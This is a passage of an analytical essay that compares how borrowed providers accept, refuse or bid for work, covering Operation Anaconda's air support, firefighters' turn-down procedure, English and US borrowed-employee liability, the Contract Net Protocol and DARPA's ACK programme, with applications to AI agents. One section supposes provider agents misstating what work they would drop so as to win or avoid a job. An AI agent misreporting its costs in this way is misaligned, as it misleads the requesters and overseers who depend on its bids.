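Hagenbeck complained publicly about the air support. He said that, by the Air Force's own account, it took 26 minutes to calculate exactly where a guided bomb should hit. The aircraft then had to wait for a place in the crowded airspace, so a strike took from 26 minutes to several hours.

The U.S. Air Force replied that he had misread the figure. The 26 minutes was the average time for the whole response, in a sample of only 34 strikes with both times on record. The median was 20 minutes, and 24 of the 34 took 30 minutes or less. The history also quotes a preliminary Central Command report, which found that all requests had been met and that there were always more aircraft than needed.

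The Air Force is probably right about the figure, but its reply does not settle the complaint. Five of the 34 strikes took 50 minutes or more, which is a long time to wait under mortar fire. The sample is also too small to show that delays were rare. According to the same Central Command report, the divided system made units compete for aircraft and made it harder to distribute strikes as Hagenbeck wanted. A platoon could wait a long time for the aircraft it needed even when there were plenty overhead.

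The Air Force's explanation is that the ground planners told it about the operation too late and that no single commander had authority over all the forces involved. Moseley thought the ball was "dropped first" around 17 February, when the land command took over a plan that had grown out of a special operations raid. The history openly describes the mess at Bagram, but it is one party's account of a dispute, and much of its commentary comes from Moseley and Corley.

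Mark Davis argued in a 2004 Air University thesis, *Operation Anaconda: Command and Confusion in Joint Warfare*, that the command relationships had never been properly set up. If so, much of the responsibility belongs to Central Command rather than the two services, because only the superior of both commanders could have set them up. The six lines of guidance fit his argument, and so does the fact that Franks heard Moseley's conditions four days before the battle and let the plan go ahead.

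Kugler puts more weight on the plan. In his account, the "multi-headed" command did not seem to matter while each force had a fixed role, but it began to matter when Zia withdrew and several commanders had to agree on a new plan under fire. Kugler and colleagues add that both the ground and air forces would have been better prepared if Hagenbeck's headquarters had anticipated the battle it had to fight. The two studies are not independent. Both come from the National Defense University, Kugler worked on both, and the one dated 2009 was finished in September 2003 and then held for security clearance.

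I think both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Planning earlier would fix the late notice, while the poorly defined relationships would need a better directive from higher command.

### What changed during the battle and before Iraq

Moseley sent two experienced officers to Bagram to help the air support cell. They arrived on 5 March and reported that the situation was worse than he had thought. He also moved A-10s, aircraft designed for close air support, nearer to the valley. Pilots began to act as airborne controllers, and one described himself as "a big time traffic cop". The operations centre opened zones where aircraft could attack preselected targets when no controller had an urgent request. After Takur Ghar, special operations teams had to tell Hagenbeck's headquarters what they were doing.

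Kugler says that by the third day Moseley's side had also given Hagenbeck's headquarters the authority to allocate sorties. But the handover may have been less clear. The airman running the cell at Bagram told the U.S. Air Force that he thought the on-call aircraft were his to assign, while the operations centre insisted they belonged to it.

On 9 March the troops attacked Objective Ginger, a position near Takur Ghar where enemy fire had driven them back on the first day. Planes and helicopters bombarded the area for 75 minutes beforehand, and the infantry held the position by the next morning. The enemy was weaker by then and the Americans had more mortars, so better coordination doesn't fully explain the success. But Moseley still commanded the planes, which suggests that the separate command had not been the main obstacle.

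After the battle, the military set up a full joint task force in Afghanistan under a senior Army general, with an Air Force brigadier general to advise on air operations. The task force also got a proper air support centre, and six A-10s moved to Bagram. The heads of the Army and the Air Force held talks on close air support that autumn.

Kugler reports that the two services worked together much more smoothly during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and takes this as a sign that they had learned from Anaconda. That is plausible, but the ground forces in Iraq were also much better armed and would have depended less on improvised air support.

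### What command of the aircraft would have changed

Some of the trouble would have arisen under any command structure. Hagenbeck's order assumed fewer than 200 enemy fighters in the valley, although Central Command's estimate reached about 1,000. Later estimates put the number at 700 to 1,000, mostly on the high ground rather than in the villages. Moseley says he could have surveyed the valley with reconnaissance aircraft if he had known about the plan sooner. Earlier notice might have helped, but Kugler points out that planners had already used overhead reconnaissance and scouting teams without getting an accurate picture.

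The terrain limited the aircraft too. The valley was so small that only a few aircraft could attack at once without risking a collision, and enemy fighters hid in caves until the bombs had fallen. Hagenbeck could not have changed either problem by commanding the aircraft himself.

Late notice explains much of the confusion at Bagram. Moseley says that with another week or two he would have sent a full support centre there and rehearsed with the bombers and aircraft carriers. Hagenbeck would have needed the same centre even if he had commanded the aircraft, and he had only about half his normal headquarters staff to run it. Staff at the operations centre in Saudi Arabia also knew which aircraft needed fuel and when the carriers could launch more, which nobody at Bagram knew.

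Separate control caused some of the delay. Requests had to go to another headquarters for approval, and its staff sometimes turned down strikes that ground commanders wanted. If the ground commanders had controlled the aircraft, they would not have needed that approval, but Central Command's restrictions on targets would still have applied.

Divided command did more damage among the ground forces than between them and their air support. All eight Americans who died belonged to special operations forces, according to Kugler and colleagues. Seven of them died in a mission that Hagenbeck did not control, and Kugler thinks better coordination with Hagenbeck's headquarters might have made the disaster less likely. None of the 1,411 conventional soldiers who relied on Moseley's aircraft died, partly because of body armour and poor enemy aim.

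Zia's withdrawal is the clearest case of a provider using its freedom to stop. When an aircraft failed to arrive, Hagenbeck could raise it with Mikolashek, who could raise it with Franks, but Hagenbeck and Zia had no common superior. The Americans persuaded Zia to send his men back on 4 March, but only to hold a pass at the edge of the valley. Other Afghan troops eventually made the sweep his force had agreed to make.

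## Loaned fire crews and hired crane drivers: refusal and liability

American wildland firefighters, like Zia's men, work for commanders from outside their own organisations. They have a written procedure for refusing an assignment, which calls for an explanation, an alternative plan and a warning to whoever takes over the job. Zia's men owed nobody any of these when they left the battle.

Refusing a job prevents only the harm that someone foresees. When a borrowed worker accepts a job and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the lender or the borrower pays. English judges developed much of their law on this question in disputes over cranes hired with a driver.

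### Who directs a borrowed crew

A large wildfire in the United States can involve crews from federal, state, tribal and local agencies, all working for one incident commander. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) writes standards that help them work together. Firefighters carry the essentials in the *Incident Response Pocket Guide*, which NWCG (2025) intends for people in the field, up to the commander of a moderately complex fire. NWCG (2026) reports distributing more than 300,000 copies of that edition.

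The home agency remains the crew's employer. It pays and disciplines its firefighters and can normally call them home. It also decides which rules they follow, because NWCG lets each member agency choose whether to adopt its standards. *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations*, a National Interagency Fire Center handbook for federal fire managers, tells employees who work on fires to keep complying with all agency policies.

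The incident commander sets the objectives for the fire and gives each crew its work through a chain of supervisors. This authority resembles the military's tactical control. The commander can send a borrowed crew to a ridge but cannot change the rules of the crew's home agency.

As in mission command, NWCG expects leaders to explain the purpose of an assignment as well as the task. They must also describe the result they want, for example that nothing is burning near a cleared strip of ground by evening.

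### How a crew turns down an assignment

NWCG gives every firefighter a right and an obligation to report safety problems, and requires supervisors to take the reports seriously. A firefighter who thinks an assignment is unsafe must also suggest, as far as possible, a safe way to complete it. NWCG calls the result a refusal, or "turn down", only if the two sides cannot agree on an alternative.

The guide gives four grounds for a turn down:

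- The assignment violates safe work practices.
- Environmental conditions make the work unsafe.
- The people asked to do it lack the necessary qualifications or experience.
- The equipment is defective.

The firefighter must also have assessed the risks and whether anyone can control them. The grounds for refusal don't cover a crew that thinks the work is pointless or whose home agency wants it back. A supporting commander in the military has broader grounds for refusal, which include having a higher-priority task.

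The procedure then has four steps:

1. The firefighter tells the supervisor directly that he or she is turning down the assignment as given, and documents the reasons using standard safety criteria such as NWCG's 10 Standard Firefighting Orders.
2. The supervisor immediately notifies the safety officer. If the fire has no safety officer, the supervisor notifies the section chief or the incident commander.
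3. If the supervisor asks another crew to do the job, the supervisor must tell that crew that someone has already turned it down, and why.
4. If the hazard is still there, or if someone acted unsafely, the firefighter also files a report with SAFENET, for hazards on the ground, or SAFECOM, for hazards in the air.

Suppose a supervisor tells a borrowed crew to stay at a house while the fire passes. NWCG tells crews not to commit to this unless they have found a safety zone there, an area where a firefighter can survive without a fire shelter. A crew that cannot find one has grounds to refuse, but it can also offer an alternative from NWCG's guide. The crew can close the windows, clear away small flammable items, leave before the fire arrives and return once it has passed. If the supervisor accepts, the crew does not have to refuse the assignment, and the house has a better chance of surviving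 than if the crew had just driven off.

If the supervisor does not accept, the crew can stay out of danger, but NWCG states that "these actions do not stop an operation from being carried out." The third step is important because, without it, a supervisor could go from crew to crew until one failed to notice the hazard. It also lets the next crew check whether the reason applies to them. The last crew's broken pump would not matter to a crew with a working one, but a change in the wind would endanger both.

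The same rule would help in the pay-run example. If the network agent refused to disconnect the 12 machines, it would have to explain that the pay run was still using them, and it could offer to let them reach only the payroll server. If the security agent then asked a separate agent that manages the firewall to block the machines, it would have to pass on the refusal and the reason. Otherwise, the firewall agent might unknowingly stop the pay run. The Agent2Agent protocol lets an agent mark a task as rejected, but the firewall agent would not know about the rejection unless someone told it.

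### Pressure to accept

Crews may hesitate to use the procedure. NWCG's list of hazardous attitudes includes being afraid to speak up or disagree, and a hired pilot also depends on the requester for future work. An aviation notice from the Department of the Interior (2016) gives the pilot the final decision on whether to fly. If anyone threatens, even by implication, to send people home, reassign them or take action against their contract for refusing a risk, the threat must be reported to aviation safety managers, who then take it up with the contracting officer.

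Pilots also have a slightly different procedure. NWCG's *Properly Refusing Risk*, which covers airtanker pilots and the supervisors who direct aircraft over a fire, makes proposing a safe alternative optional. That may be because a pilot often knows less about what else would help the people on the ground.

The main procedure has changed little in more than 20 years. *How to Properly Refuse Risk* (2003) has almost the same wording as the current guide. The procedure has also spread beyond the federal agencies to Santa Clara County (2020), in California, which includes it in the mutual aid plan its local fire services use when lending crews to each other. Its long use suggests that fire agencies find it workable, but the rules alone are not evidence of how often crews refuse or what happens to them afterwards.

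### A crane with its driver

A worker who accepts a job can still do it badly and hurt a bystander. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the worker is on loan, the court must first decide which firm counts as the employer. The judgments discussed here are about human employees and do not settle who pays for harm done by software.

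In *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893), a company had lent a crane and its driver to a firm loading a ship, and the driver's negligence injured someone. The English Court of Appeal held that the lender was not liable because it had given up the power to control the driver in that work.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the opposite result about half a century later in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, on facts that look much the same. The Harbour Board hired out a mobile crane and its driver to Coggins & Griffith, a firm that loaded and unloaded ships. The driver negligently injured McFarlane, who was checking cargo for another company at a Liverpool dock.

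Both sides had evidence. The summary in Lloyd's Law Reports (1945) records that the Board paid the driver's wages and that only the Board could dismiss him. But the stevedores directed the crane's work at the dock, and the Board's own regulations for hiring out cranes included the clause "The drivers so provided shall be the servants of the applicants". "Servant" was the legal term for an employee, and the applicants were the firms that hired the cranes, so under the clause the driver worked for the stevedores. The Board still lost at the trial, in the Court of Appeal and in the House of Lords.

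The Lords presumed that a worker's permanent employer remains responsible, and an employer who wants to shift that responsibility to a hirer has a heavy burden of proof. The Board had to show that the stevedores had the right to control how the driver did the negligent act. The stevedores could tell him what to lift and where to put it, but they had no authority over how he worked the crane. His handling of the crane caused the accident, so the Board was liable.

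The hirer is liable if the mistake is in its own part of the work. According to Brightmine's *Employment law cases*, the hirer would have counted as the driver's employer if the negligence had been in how the hirer used the crane. For example, the stevedores might have told the driver to swing a load over people who had not been warned, which could have hurt someone even if he worked the controls perfectly.

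A hirer's liability depends on whether it had authority over the driver's method, even if it never used that authority. A hirer entitled to correct a driver therefore cannot escape liability by saying nothing. But the rule may also discourage hirers from asking for that authority, because a cautious firm that reserves the right to correct a driver's technique could have to pay for an accident when a less cautious firm would not.

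The Lords also stressed that such cases depend on their facts. The lender in 1893 may have given up more control than the Harbour Board did, which would reconcile the two decisions, but a firm that rents out cranes could not easily have predicted both. Later courts have kept the presumption in favour of the hirer. In *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (2008), the Court of Appeal described liability for a borrowed employee as exceptional.

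### The borrowed servant rule in the United States

American courts have a similar doctrine called the borrowed servant rule. When one employer lends a worker to another, the worker can become the second employer's servant for a particular task, and the second employer is then liable for the worker's negligence in that task. The worker may remain the first employer's servant for everything else.

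The US Supreme Court faced a case much like *Mersey Docks* in *Standard Oil v. Anderson* (1909). A winch operator employed by Standard Oil was helping a stevedore load a ship, and his negligence injured a longshoreman in the hold. The stevedore's men signalled to him when to raise and lower the loads. The court held Standard Oil liable because the signals were information he needed for the job, not orders from a new employer.

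The court looked for authority that the worker was bound to obey. This distinction between authority and signals is useful because people who work together constantly tell each other what to do. If every signal counted as control, anyone who asked for a service and said when they needed it would become the provider's employer.

State courts apply the rule differently, and some can hold both employers liable. The same question could come up if a loaned fire crew damaged someone's property, but fire agencies are public bodies, and special statutes or the agencies' agreement may decide who pays.

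### When both firms could have prevented the accident

English lawyers long assumed that only one firm could be vicariously liable for a lent worker. *The borrowed employee* (Brodie, 2010) describes this as the traditional view where the two businesses are genuinely separate. The Court of Appeal rejected the assumption in 2005 in *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others*.

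A factory owner hired a contractor to install air conditioning. The contractor gave the ducting work to a subcontractor. The subcontractor got a fitter and his mate from a third firm, which supplied only labour. The two worked in the roof under another fitter, who supervised them for the subcontractor.

The fitter sent his mate to fetch some parts. The mate came back by crawling through the ducting instead of using the boards laid for the purpose. The ducting moved and broke part of the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory.

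The Court of Appeal set out the reasoning again a few months later in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure Ltd & Ors* (2006), another dispute over a hired worker. In the earlier case, Lord Justice May had asked who was entitled, and in theory obliged, to control the mate's negligent act so as to prevent it. The labour supplier's fitter and the subcontractor's supervisor were both there and could have told him not to crawl through the ducts, so the court held both firms liable.

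May did not expect courts to hold both employers liable often. He doubted that a court reconsidering the earlier English cases he had discussed would have done so in any of them. When two firms share control, he thought it highly likely that they share it equally. This helps courts, because it would be difficult to decide which of two people in a roof space had slightly more power to stop a third.

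Lord Justice Rix agreed that the firms shared control, but he also considered it important that the mate was part of both firms' teams. That shifts some attention from the accident to the businesses. A firm that recruits and trains workers and earns money by hiring them out has a reason to pay for their mistakes, even when someone else gives the orders. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach in a case about abuse at a Catholic school.

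### The doorman and the limits of the control test

*Hawley* shows why a court's choice of approach matters. Luminar, which owned a chain of clubs, hired doormen from a security company, ASE. One of them had worked at the same club for about two years when he punched a man outside and caused permanent brain damage.

Luminar made the argument that had succeeded for the stevedores. It said that it had hired a specialist, and that telling the doormen where to stand and whom to admit did not amount to controlling how they worked. The trial judge disagreed, finding that Luminar had enough control to count as the doorman's temporary employer, and held the club liable. Luminar's appeal did not change that. In *Bounced into liability*, the solicitor Simon Allen took the judgment as confirmation that the control test was "still of crucial importance".

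The line between task and method is harder to draw for a doorman than for a crane driver. Stevedores may not know how to drive a crane, but a club manager can tell a doorman to be less rough, and has many chances to do so when the doorman works at the same club for two years. The stevedores had hired a crane to load a ship, whereas Luminar's doormen were closer to permanent staff.

But ASE had made its own mistake before the doorman arrived at the club. He had not completed his registration with the local council, and he had convinced ASE otherwise with a badge that was either forged or someone else's. Luminar argued that ASE would not have employed him if it had checked. This mistake matters little if liability depends on who could have prevented the punch, because ASE's chance to prevent it had passed by then, but it would matter more if the test were whose business the doorman belonged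 to. The trial judge nevertheless set ASE's contribution to Luminar's costs at nil.

Long loans raise a similar problem in sport. Brown (2022), in *Vicarious liability for on-loan sports participants*, asks which club should be liable when a player on loan negligently injures an opponent, and argues that courts should avoid unhelpful presumptions about the permanent employer. The objection seems fair when a player spends a season with another club, because the club that lent him does not choose the team or its tactics and has little chance to prevent a reckless tackle.

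Sometimes neither firm has anyone at the scene. In the Court of Appeal case *Berry v Ashtead Plant Hire Co Ltd & Ors* (2011), a man was delivering accommodation units to a music festival when his lorry's crane, or the unit it was lifting, touched a live power cable. The shock left him with severe brain damage. He needed care costing £464 a day, but the haulage firm and the plant hire company each claimed the other had been his employer for the delivery.

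A lower court had ordered both firms to pay him money before the trial, reasoning that one of them must be liable. The Court of Appeal was not convinced by the claims of negligence or an unsafe system of work, because neither firm controlled the festival site and it was unclear what either should have done differently. But it cited an older judgment that employers who send workers to other people's premises "cannot renounce all responsibility for their safety". Similarly, in US military practice, the supporting commander remains responsible for risk to the force. An employer's duties, however, depend on what it knew and could reasonably have controlled.

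### What a contract can change

The clause in the Harbour Board's regulations failed because the Board tried to use it against McFarlane, the injured person, who had not agreed to it. According to Brightmine, the terms agreed between a hirer and an employer cannot affect their liability to the injured person. The two firms can still agree on which of them finally pays.

Firms often do this with an indemnity, a promise by one to reimburse the other. In *Burkey v. Mersey Docks and Harbour Board* (1945), a separate case about an injured dock labourer reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, the Harbour Board's terms required the hirers to supply the slings and chains, prepare the loads and "take all risks" connected with them. Terms like these may let a crane owner pay the injured person and then try to recover the money from the hirer. In *Viasystems*, the main contractor accepted that it was liable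 to the factory's owner under their contract, then sought an indemnity from the others, according to Estates Gazette's report.

The provider can therefore be fully liable to the victim and still end up paying nothing, or the other way round. This means the party that controls the work need not bear the cost of an accident. For example, a crane owner can keep sole control of how its drivers operate and have the hirer bear the risk, but the owner then has less financial reason to train its drivers well.

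An indemnity also protects only to the extent that the firm giving it can pay. In its contract with Luminar, ASE had accepted liability for its staff's defaults, but it went into liquidation in 2002 and had no assets. Its insurers refused to pay, and the court had to consider whether a policy for "accidental bodily injury" covered a deliberate punch. The trial judge held that it did.

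## Requests answered by bids: the Contract Net Protocol and DARPA's capability market

The stevedores in Liverpool and the club chain in *Hawley* had each chosen a provider before anything went wrong. A requester with several possible providers can instead announce the job and choose among those that offer to do it. Computer scientists were experimenting with this in the early 1970s, and the best-known set of rules, the Contract Net Protocol, dates from 1980. Forty years later DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried a similar idea with aircraft, ships and air defence batteries.

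### Announcement, bid, award and report

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) sets out rules for a network of computers, or "nodes", that work together on one problem. No node has enough information to solve the whole problem, and no central scheduler assigns the work, so a node with a task to give away has to find a suitable idle node itself. Smith calls the node that gives out a task its manager and the node that carries it out its contractor. As in a military support relationship, the roles belong to the task, so a node is often the manager of one task and the contractor for another at the same time.

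His example is a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic. Some nodes have sensors but little processing power, while others can process a lot of data but have no sensors. Node 25, one of the processing nodes, needs sensor nodes to collect signals for it. The two sides exchange four kinds of message:

1. **Task announcement.** Node 25 broadcasts the task to every node. The message has four parts. The eligibility rule admits only nodes with a sensor in Area A. A short description gives the type of task and node 25's position. The bid specification asks for the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors. The deadline for bids is 17:30 on 28 February 1979.
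2. **Bid.** Node 42 replies with its position and its three sensors, two of type S and one of type T.
3. **Award.** Node 25 gives node 42 the contract and tells it to use the two type S sensors.
4. **Report.** Node 42 sends its results, either in instalments or all at once when it has finished.

The eligibility rule prevents bids that have no chance of success, and the bid specification lets the manager compare bids on the same terms. The short description lets a node rank the task against others announced to it.

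Managers and sensor nodes both choose whom they work with. A manager selects bidders to get different types of sensors spread across its area. A sensor node selects the nearest manager, because messages over a short distance are less likely to fail. The node therefore collects announcements and waits to bid until just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from. A manager can award the contract before the deadline, as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives.

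A bidder can also list what it would need to do the job, such as a piece of software, and the manager sends those items with the award. An idle node can then take on work it was not originally equipped for.

The manager sets the goal and usually leaves the method to the contractor, though node 25 chose the sensors. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts to other nodes, which makes it the manager of those subcontracts. The original manager can end the contract at any time, and the contractor must then end its subcontracts too, but it continues its work for other managers.

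Smith did less about checking results. A manager can ask for interim reports, and the contractor pauses after each one so the manager can look at the work before telling it to continue. But unless the programmer writes a check for that type of task, Smith's software adds whatever the contractor reports to the results. That was reasonable in a network where every node worked for the same user and none had a reason to lie.

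### Silence, refusal and several managers

A node can decline a task by not replying. This saves messages, which then took a lot of resources to send, but the manager can't tell why it received no bids. Every suitable node may be busy, a free node may have ranked other work higher, or the network may have no node capable of the task.

Smith therefore lets a manager that has received no bids require an immediate answer. A node can reply that it is busy, that it is ineligible, or that it has ranked the task too low to bid on. If all the nodes are busy, the manager can try again later. If all are ineligible, waiting won't help, so the manager has to relax its conditions or do the task itself.

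A manager that has already chosen a node can skip the bidding and send it the contract directly. The protocol provides a refusal message, with a space for the reason, only in this case. The node must refuse if it does not meet the eligibility rule or has no procedures for that type of task. Otherwise it decides by its own criteria, and it accepts by default.

Once a node has bid, it cannot refuse the award. It can have several bids open at once, so it may win several contracts together. It does them in the order they arrived, so an urgent task may have to wait behind a trivial one. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, as an earlier bidding system had done, but this would have added at least one message to every contract. He called such choices tentative. The only result he reported was that his rule for when to bid had performed well so far, and he did not compare the protocol with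 a central scheduler.

Each contractor also ranks the managers' requests itself, and so decides how to use its own time. Smith explains in a footnote that attaching a priority number to each task would not generally be enough, because it would assume that all nodes agree on what is important and that importance can be measured on a single scale.

Bidding would do little for the company with 40 suspect machines, because it helps a requester choose among providers and the company has only one network agent. The security and payroll agents would both send their requests to that agent, which would rank them by its own criteria, and the two teams disagree about what those criteria should be. Smith thought his protocol was best suited to problems that divide into fairly independent tasks.

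The protocol later became a standard. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2000) issued a preliminary specification for a version in which contractors answer an announcement with either a proposal or an explicit refusal. The manager also tells losing bidders they lost, which Smith had avoided because of the extra traffic. A separate FIPA protocol covers requests to a single agent, which can agree or refuse. According to the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols*, FIPA's definition of "refuse" includes explaining why.

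Developers now use the same steps with AI agents built on language models. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a manager agent announces a task, and the bidders reply with an estimated completion time, their confidence and the resources they need. The guide's sample code gives bidders ten seconds to reply.

These bids are harder to judge than node 42's. A sensor is either of type S or it isn't, but an agent that reports 90 per cent confidence in its legal research gives the manager little to compare. *COALESCE* (2025), a paper on outsourcing between AI agents, notes that language models' skills are often qualitative and that their performance on a task varies from one attempt to the next. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) adds that Smith's protocol has no thorough way to verify that bidders can do what they claim.

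### A price for withdrawing

Smith's managers could cancel a half-finished contract without paying for it. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that this worked because the agents were not self-interested, so losing effort did not matter to a contractor. It would matter to a business, so bidding systems for self-interested agents usually made contracts binding on both sides, even when something better came along or a machine broke down.

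The parties can write exceptions into the contract, but they may not know everything that could happen, and the list grows quickly when events can occur in combination. If a data centre promises to run a job unless one of its own machines fails, it may also be the only party that can see whether one has failed, which gives it an incentive to lie.

Sandholm and Lesser instead set a withdrawal penalty for each side in advance. Either side can then leave at any time, for any reason, by paying its penalty to the other. The contract ranges from hardly binding when there is no penalty to effectively binding when the penalty is very high. They had published a short early version of this work as a 1996 conference paper, *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*.

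Suppose a requester has agreed to pay a provider 10, and either side can withdraw by paying the other 2. The requester then finds someone else who would do the job for 7. If it withdraws and switches, it pays 9 in total and saves 1. The provider loses the job but keeps the 2 and can look for other work.

The requester might still wait for the provider to withdraw first. If the provider does, the requester receives 2 and then pays 7 elsewhere, for a net cost of 5. If the provider stays, the requester pays the full 10. On these numbers, the requester expects to pay less by waiting if it thinks the chance that the provider will leave is more than one in five. The provider may be waiting for the same reason, and they can end up keeping a contract that both would do better to abandon.

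It is therefore not obvious that an exit helps. Sandholm and Lesser also warn that when several people are free to react to new information, that freedom can leave them worse off. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each press a button to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, both defect and get 2 points between them. If the buttons have no labels, the players have to press at random, and their expected total rises to 4.5.

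They nevertheless prove that withdrawal penalties can raise both parties' expected payoffs and allow deals that neither would accept if the contract were binding. The proof covers two agents that care only about their average payoff and whose outside offers are independent of each other.

Being able to withdraw from a contract also saves work before the contract starts. A provider can bid on a rough estimate and do the full calculation only if it wins. It can also accept a job before it has found subcontractors for every part. A requester can offer the same job to several providers and pay to withdraw from all but one.

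The penalty compensates the other party only up to the agreed amount. Sandholm and Lesser accept that a withdrawal can hurt the party left behind more than it benefits the party that leaves, even after the payment. A fee would be of little use to an infantry commander whose aircraft leave for another job in the middle of an attack. Penalties make more sense when the requester can still find a replacement in time.

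### The work a provider drops

A provider that accepts a new job may have to abandon an old one, and its bid may not reflect that loss. Suppose two providers can produce the result a requester wants, and everyone measures value on the same scale.

| Provider | Value of its result to the requester | Value of the work it would drop | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6 |

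A requester that considers only its own interests picks provider A, whose result is worth 2 more to it than provider B's. But A would have to drop work worth 6 to its other users, while B would drop work worth 1. Choosing B therefore leaves the requester and those users better off by 3 in total.

B can win only if each bid states, in the same units, the quality of the result the provider can offer and the value of the work it would drop. The requester must also have a reason to subtract the second figure from the first, because a selfish requester that knew all four numbers would still choose A.

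Smith largely avoided the problem by letting only idle nodes bid, since they have no other work to drop. In this example, though, both providers are busy, so under his rules neither would bid, and the requester would have to wait even though B would give up very little by helping. The bids in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* list the resources an agent needs, but not what it would otherwise have done with them.

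A provider may also have reasons to misstate the figure. A's developers might want to show that other teams often use their agent. If A claims that it would drop work worth only 2, its apparent net gain rises to 7 and it beats B. Or B's team might not want the interruption. If B claims that it would drop work worth 5, its apparent net gain falls to 2 and A gets the job. Either lie reduces the total gain from 6 to 3, and the requester cannot easily detect it because only the provider can see its own queue.

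Charging for the work helps. If each provider has to bear the loss of the work it drops, A will not accept less than 6 and B will not accept less than 1. At those prices the requester is left with 3 from A and 6 from B, so even a selfish requester prefers B. But B has a reason to charge more than 1, since it could ask for almost 4 and still be the better deal. If it misjudges A's position and asks for 4.5, the job goes to A, the worse provider.

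Economists have a type of auction, called VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, that removes the reason to exaggerate. Providers submit sealed bids stating the lowest payment they would accept, and the job goes to the one with the largest net gain. The winner is paid the value of its result minus the net gain its best rival offered, so its payment does not depend on its own bid. B would get 7 − 3 = 4, which leaves it a profit of 3 after the work it drops.

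Both agents do best by bidding honestly. B cannot raise this payment by asking for more, and if it asks for too much, it loses the job and the profit. If A pretends it would accept 2, it wins and receives 9 − 6 = 3 but has to drop work worth 6.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes extending the Agent2Agent protocol with a VCG-style auction. Only the auctioneer can see a bid before the bidding closes. Each bid comes with a code computed from its contents, so a bid that was changed later would no longer match its code.

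The auction does not ensure that the other numbers in the table are accurate. The 9 and the 7 are the requester's estimates, which may be based on the providers' claims about themselves. If A's result turns out to be worth only 5, the net gain from choosing A is −1.

An honest bid can still be too low if someone else bears the loss. Suppose the work A would drop belongs to another team, and A's controller pays nothing if A drops it. A can then truthfully say that it would accept a payment of 0, and it wins with an apparent net gain of 9, although the other team loses 6. In the pay-run example, a network agent that bid this way would count its own effort to disconnect the 12 machines but not the harm from late salaries. To correct this, someone would have to charge the network team for the delay or let the payroll team bid too.

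Charging also requires a common currency. Companies have money, though departments of the same firm do not always bill each other. Military commanders do not charge each other for air strikes, and an establishing authority sets their priorities.

### DARPA's market for military effects

DARPA tried to build a market for military support anyway, in a programme called Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK). A kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, usually relies on equipment chosen in advance, often from a single military service. DARPA wanted commanders to assemble "kill webs" from whatever was available in space, in the air, on land, at sea or in cyberspace, and to change them during a battle.

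The programme's software helps a human commander make decisions, and DARPA adapted it from algorithms for online commerce. DARPA's *ACK*, the programme's web page, calls those who want an effect consumers and those who can provide it suppliers. Consumers reach a large "Capability Marketplace" through a "Virtual Liaison", which appears to be a simplified view of what the market offers. DARPA does not explain the name, but it suggests that the Virtual Liaison does some of the work of the liaison officers whom Prescott considers pivotal to military support.

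Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible, explained the system more simply at a June 2020 conference, according to C4ISRNET. He said that an available asset "raises its hand" in the system, and the person who needs help can then use it. If an aircraft can help with an Army problem, the requester does not care how it gets there. The software looks for a capability that is "good enough" for the job. Similarly, Smith's protocol lets an idle node advertise itself during busy periods instead of waiting for announcements.

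A supplier can offer an effect without revealing its method, which matters to the armed forces because the method may be secret. For example, a supplier could offer to find a ship without disclosing which satellite or listening post it will use. But under US practice a supported commander may veto a plan that endangers the mission, and must see the plan to do so. Secrecy also makes it harder to check a supplier's claim about what other work it would have to drop.

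The method also affects whether the offer is any good. Grayson said that ACK deliberately left out flight planning, which DARPA had given to another programme, ASTARTE. Operation Anaconda had enough aircraft, but they often had to wait for airspace above a small, crowded valley. An aircraft could have offered to do a task there and still have arrived too late.

Consumers and suppliers also need a language for bids and offers. DARPA says it is still investigating what this language should contain and how much computing power and bandwidth the market would need as it grows.

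DARPA names three difficulties. Commanders know little about what other domains could offer them during an operation. They need a way to compare very different options quickly. And each domain has its own authorities and missions, so it is hard to weigh the value of supporting another domain's mission against the disruption to its own missions.

The displaced-work problem is how to weigh missions against each other. The navy may know which patrol it would have to cancel to help the army, but it has no agreed way to decide whether that patrol is worth 1 or 6. DARPA does not say who would set those values. If suppliers set them, the navy can protect its patrol by valuing it highly. If the officers who rank the missions set them, the market works only when they have done so before the request arrives. The software could then compare more options than a staff officer could, but it would still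 apply someone's priorities. A framework that Google DeepMind published in 2026 also uses markets, but to match AI agents with tasks.

### What the demonstrations measured

ACK was part of a large Air Force demonstration from 31 August to 4 September 2020, with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries. DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) describes an air commander who had to decide quickly how to counter incoming threats. The programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the software analysed thousands of options, then recommended which assets to use and how to coordinate them.

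The commander made the choice. The software then passed the plan to two other systems, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept cruise missiles. A second DARPA tool, STITCHES, generated the connections between systems that weren't designed to work together.

The demonstration showed that a recommendation could reach the systems that had to act on it, which is an achievement when some military equipment is more than 40 years old. But DARPA did not report how long the software took, how often its recommendation was the best, or what a human staff would have chosen. It also did not say what the fighters would otherwise have been doing. Almost any other job can probably wait when cruise missiles are on the way, so the scenario was an easy test of the difficulty DARPA had named.

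In December 2019, DARPA gave the defence company BAE Systems a contract worth about $3.1 million to work on a different part of the problem. With Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software, BAE built the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service, which tracks a plan during an operation and generates options for fitting in new tasks.

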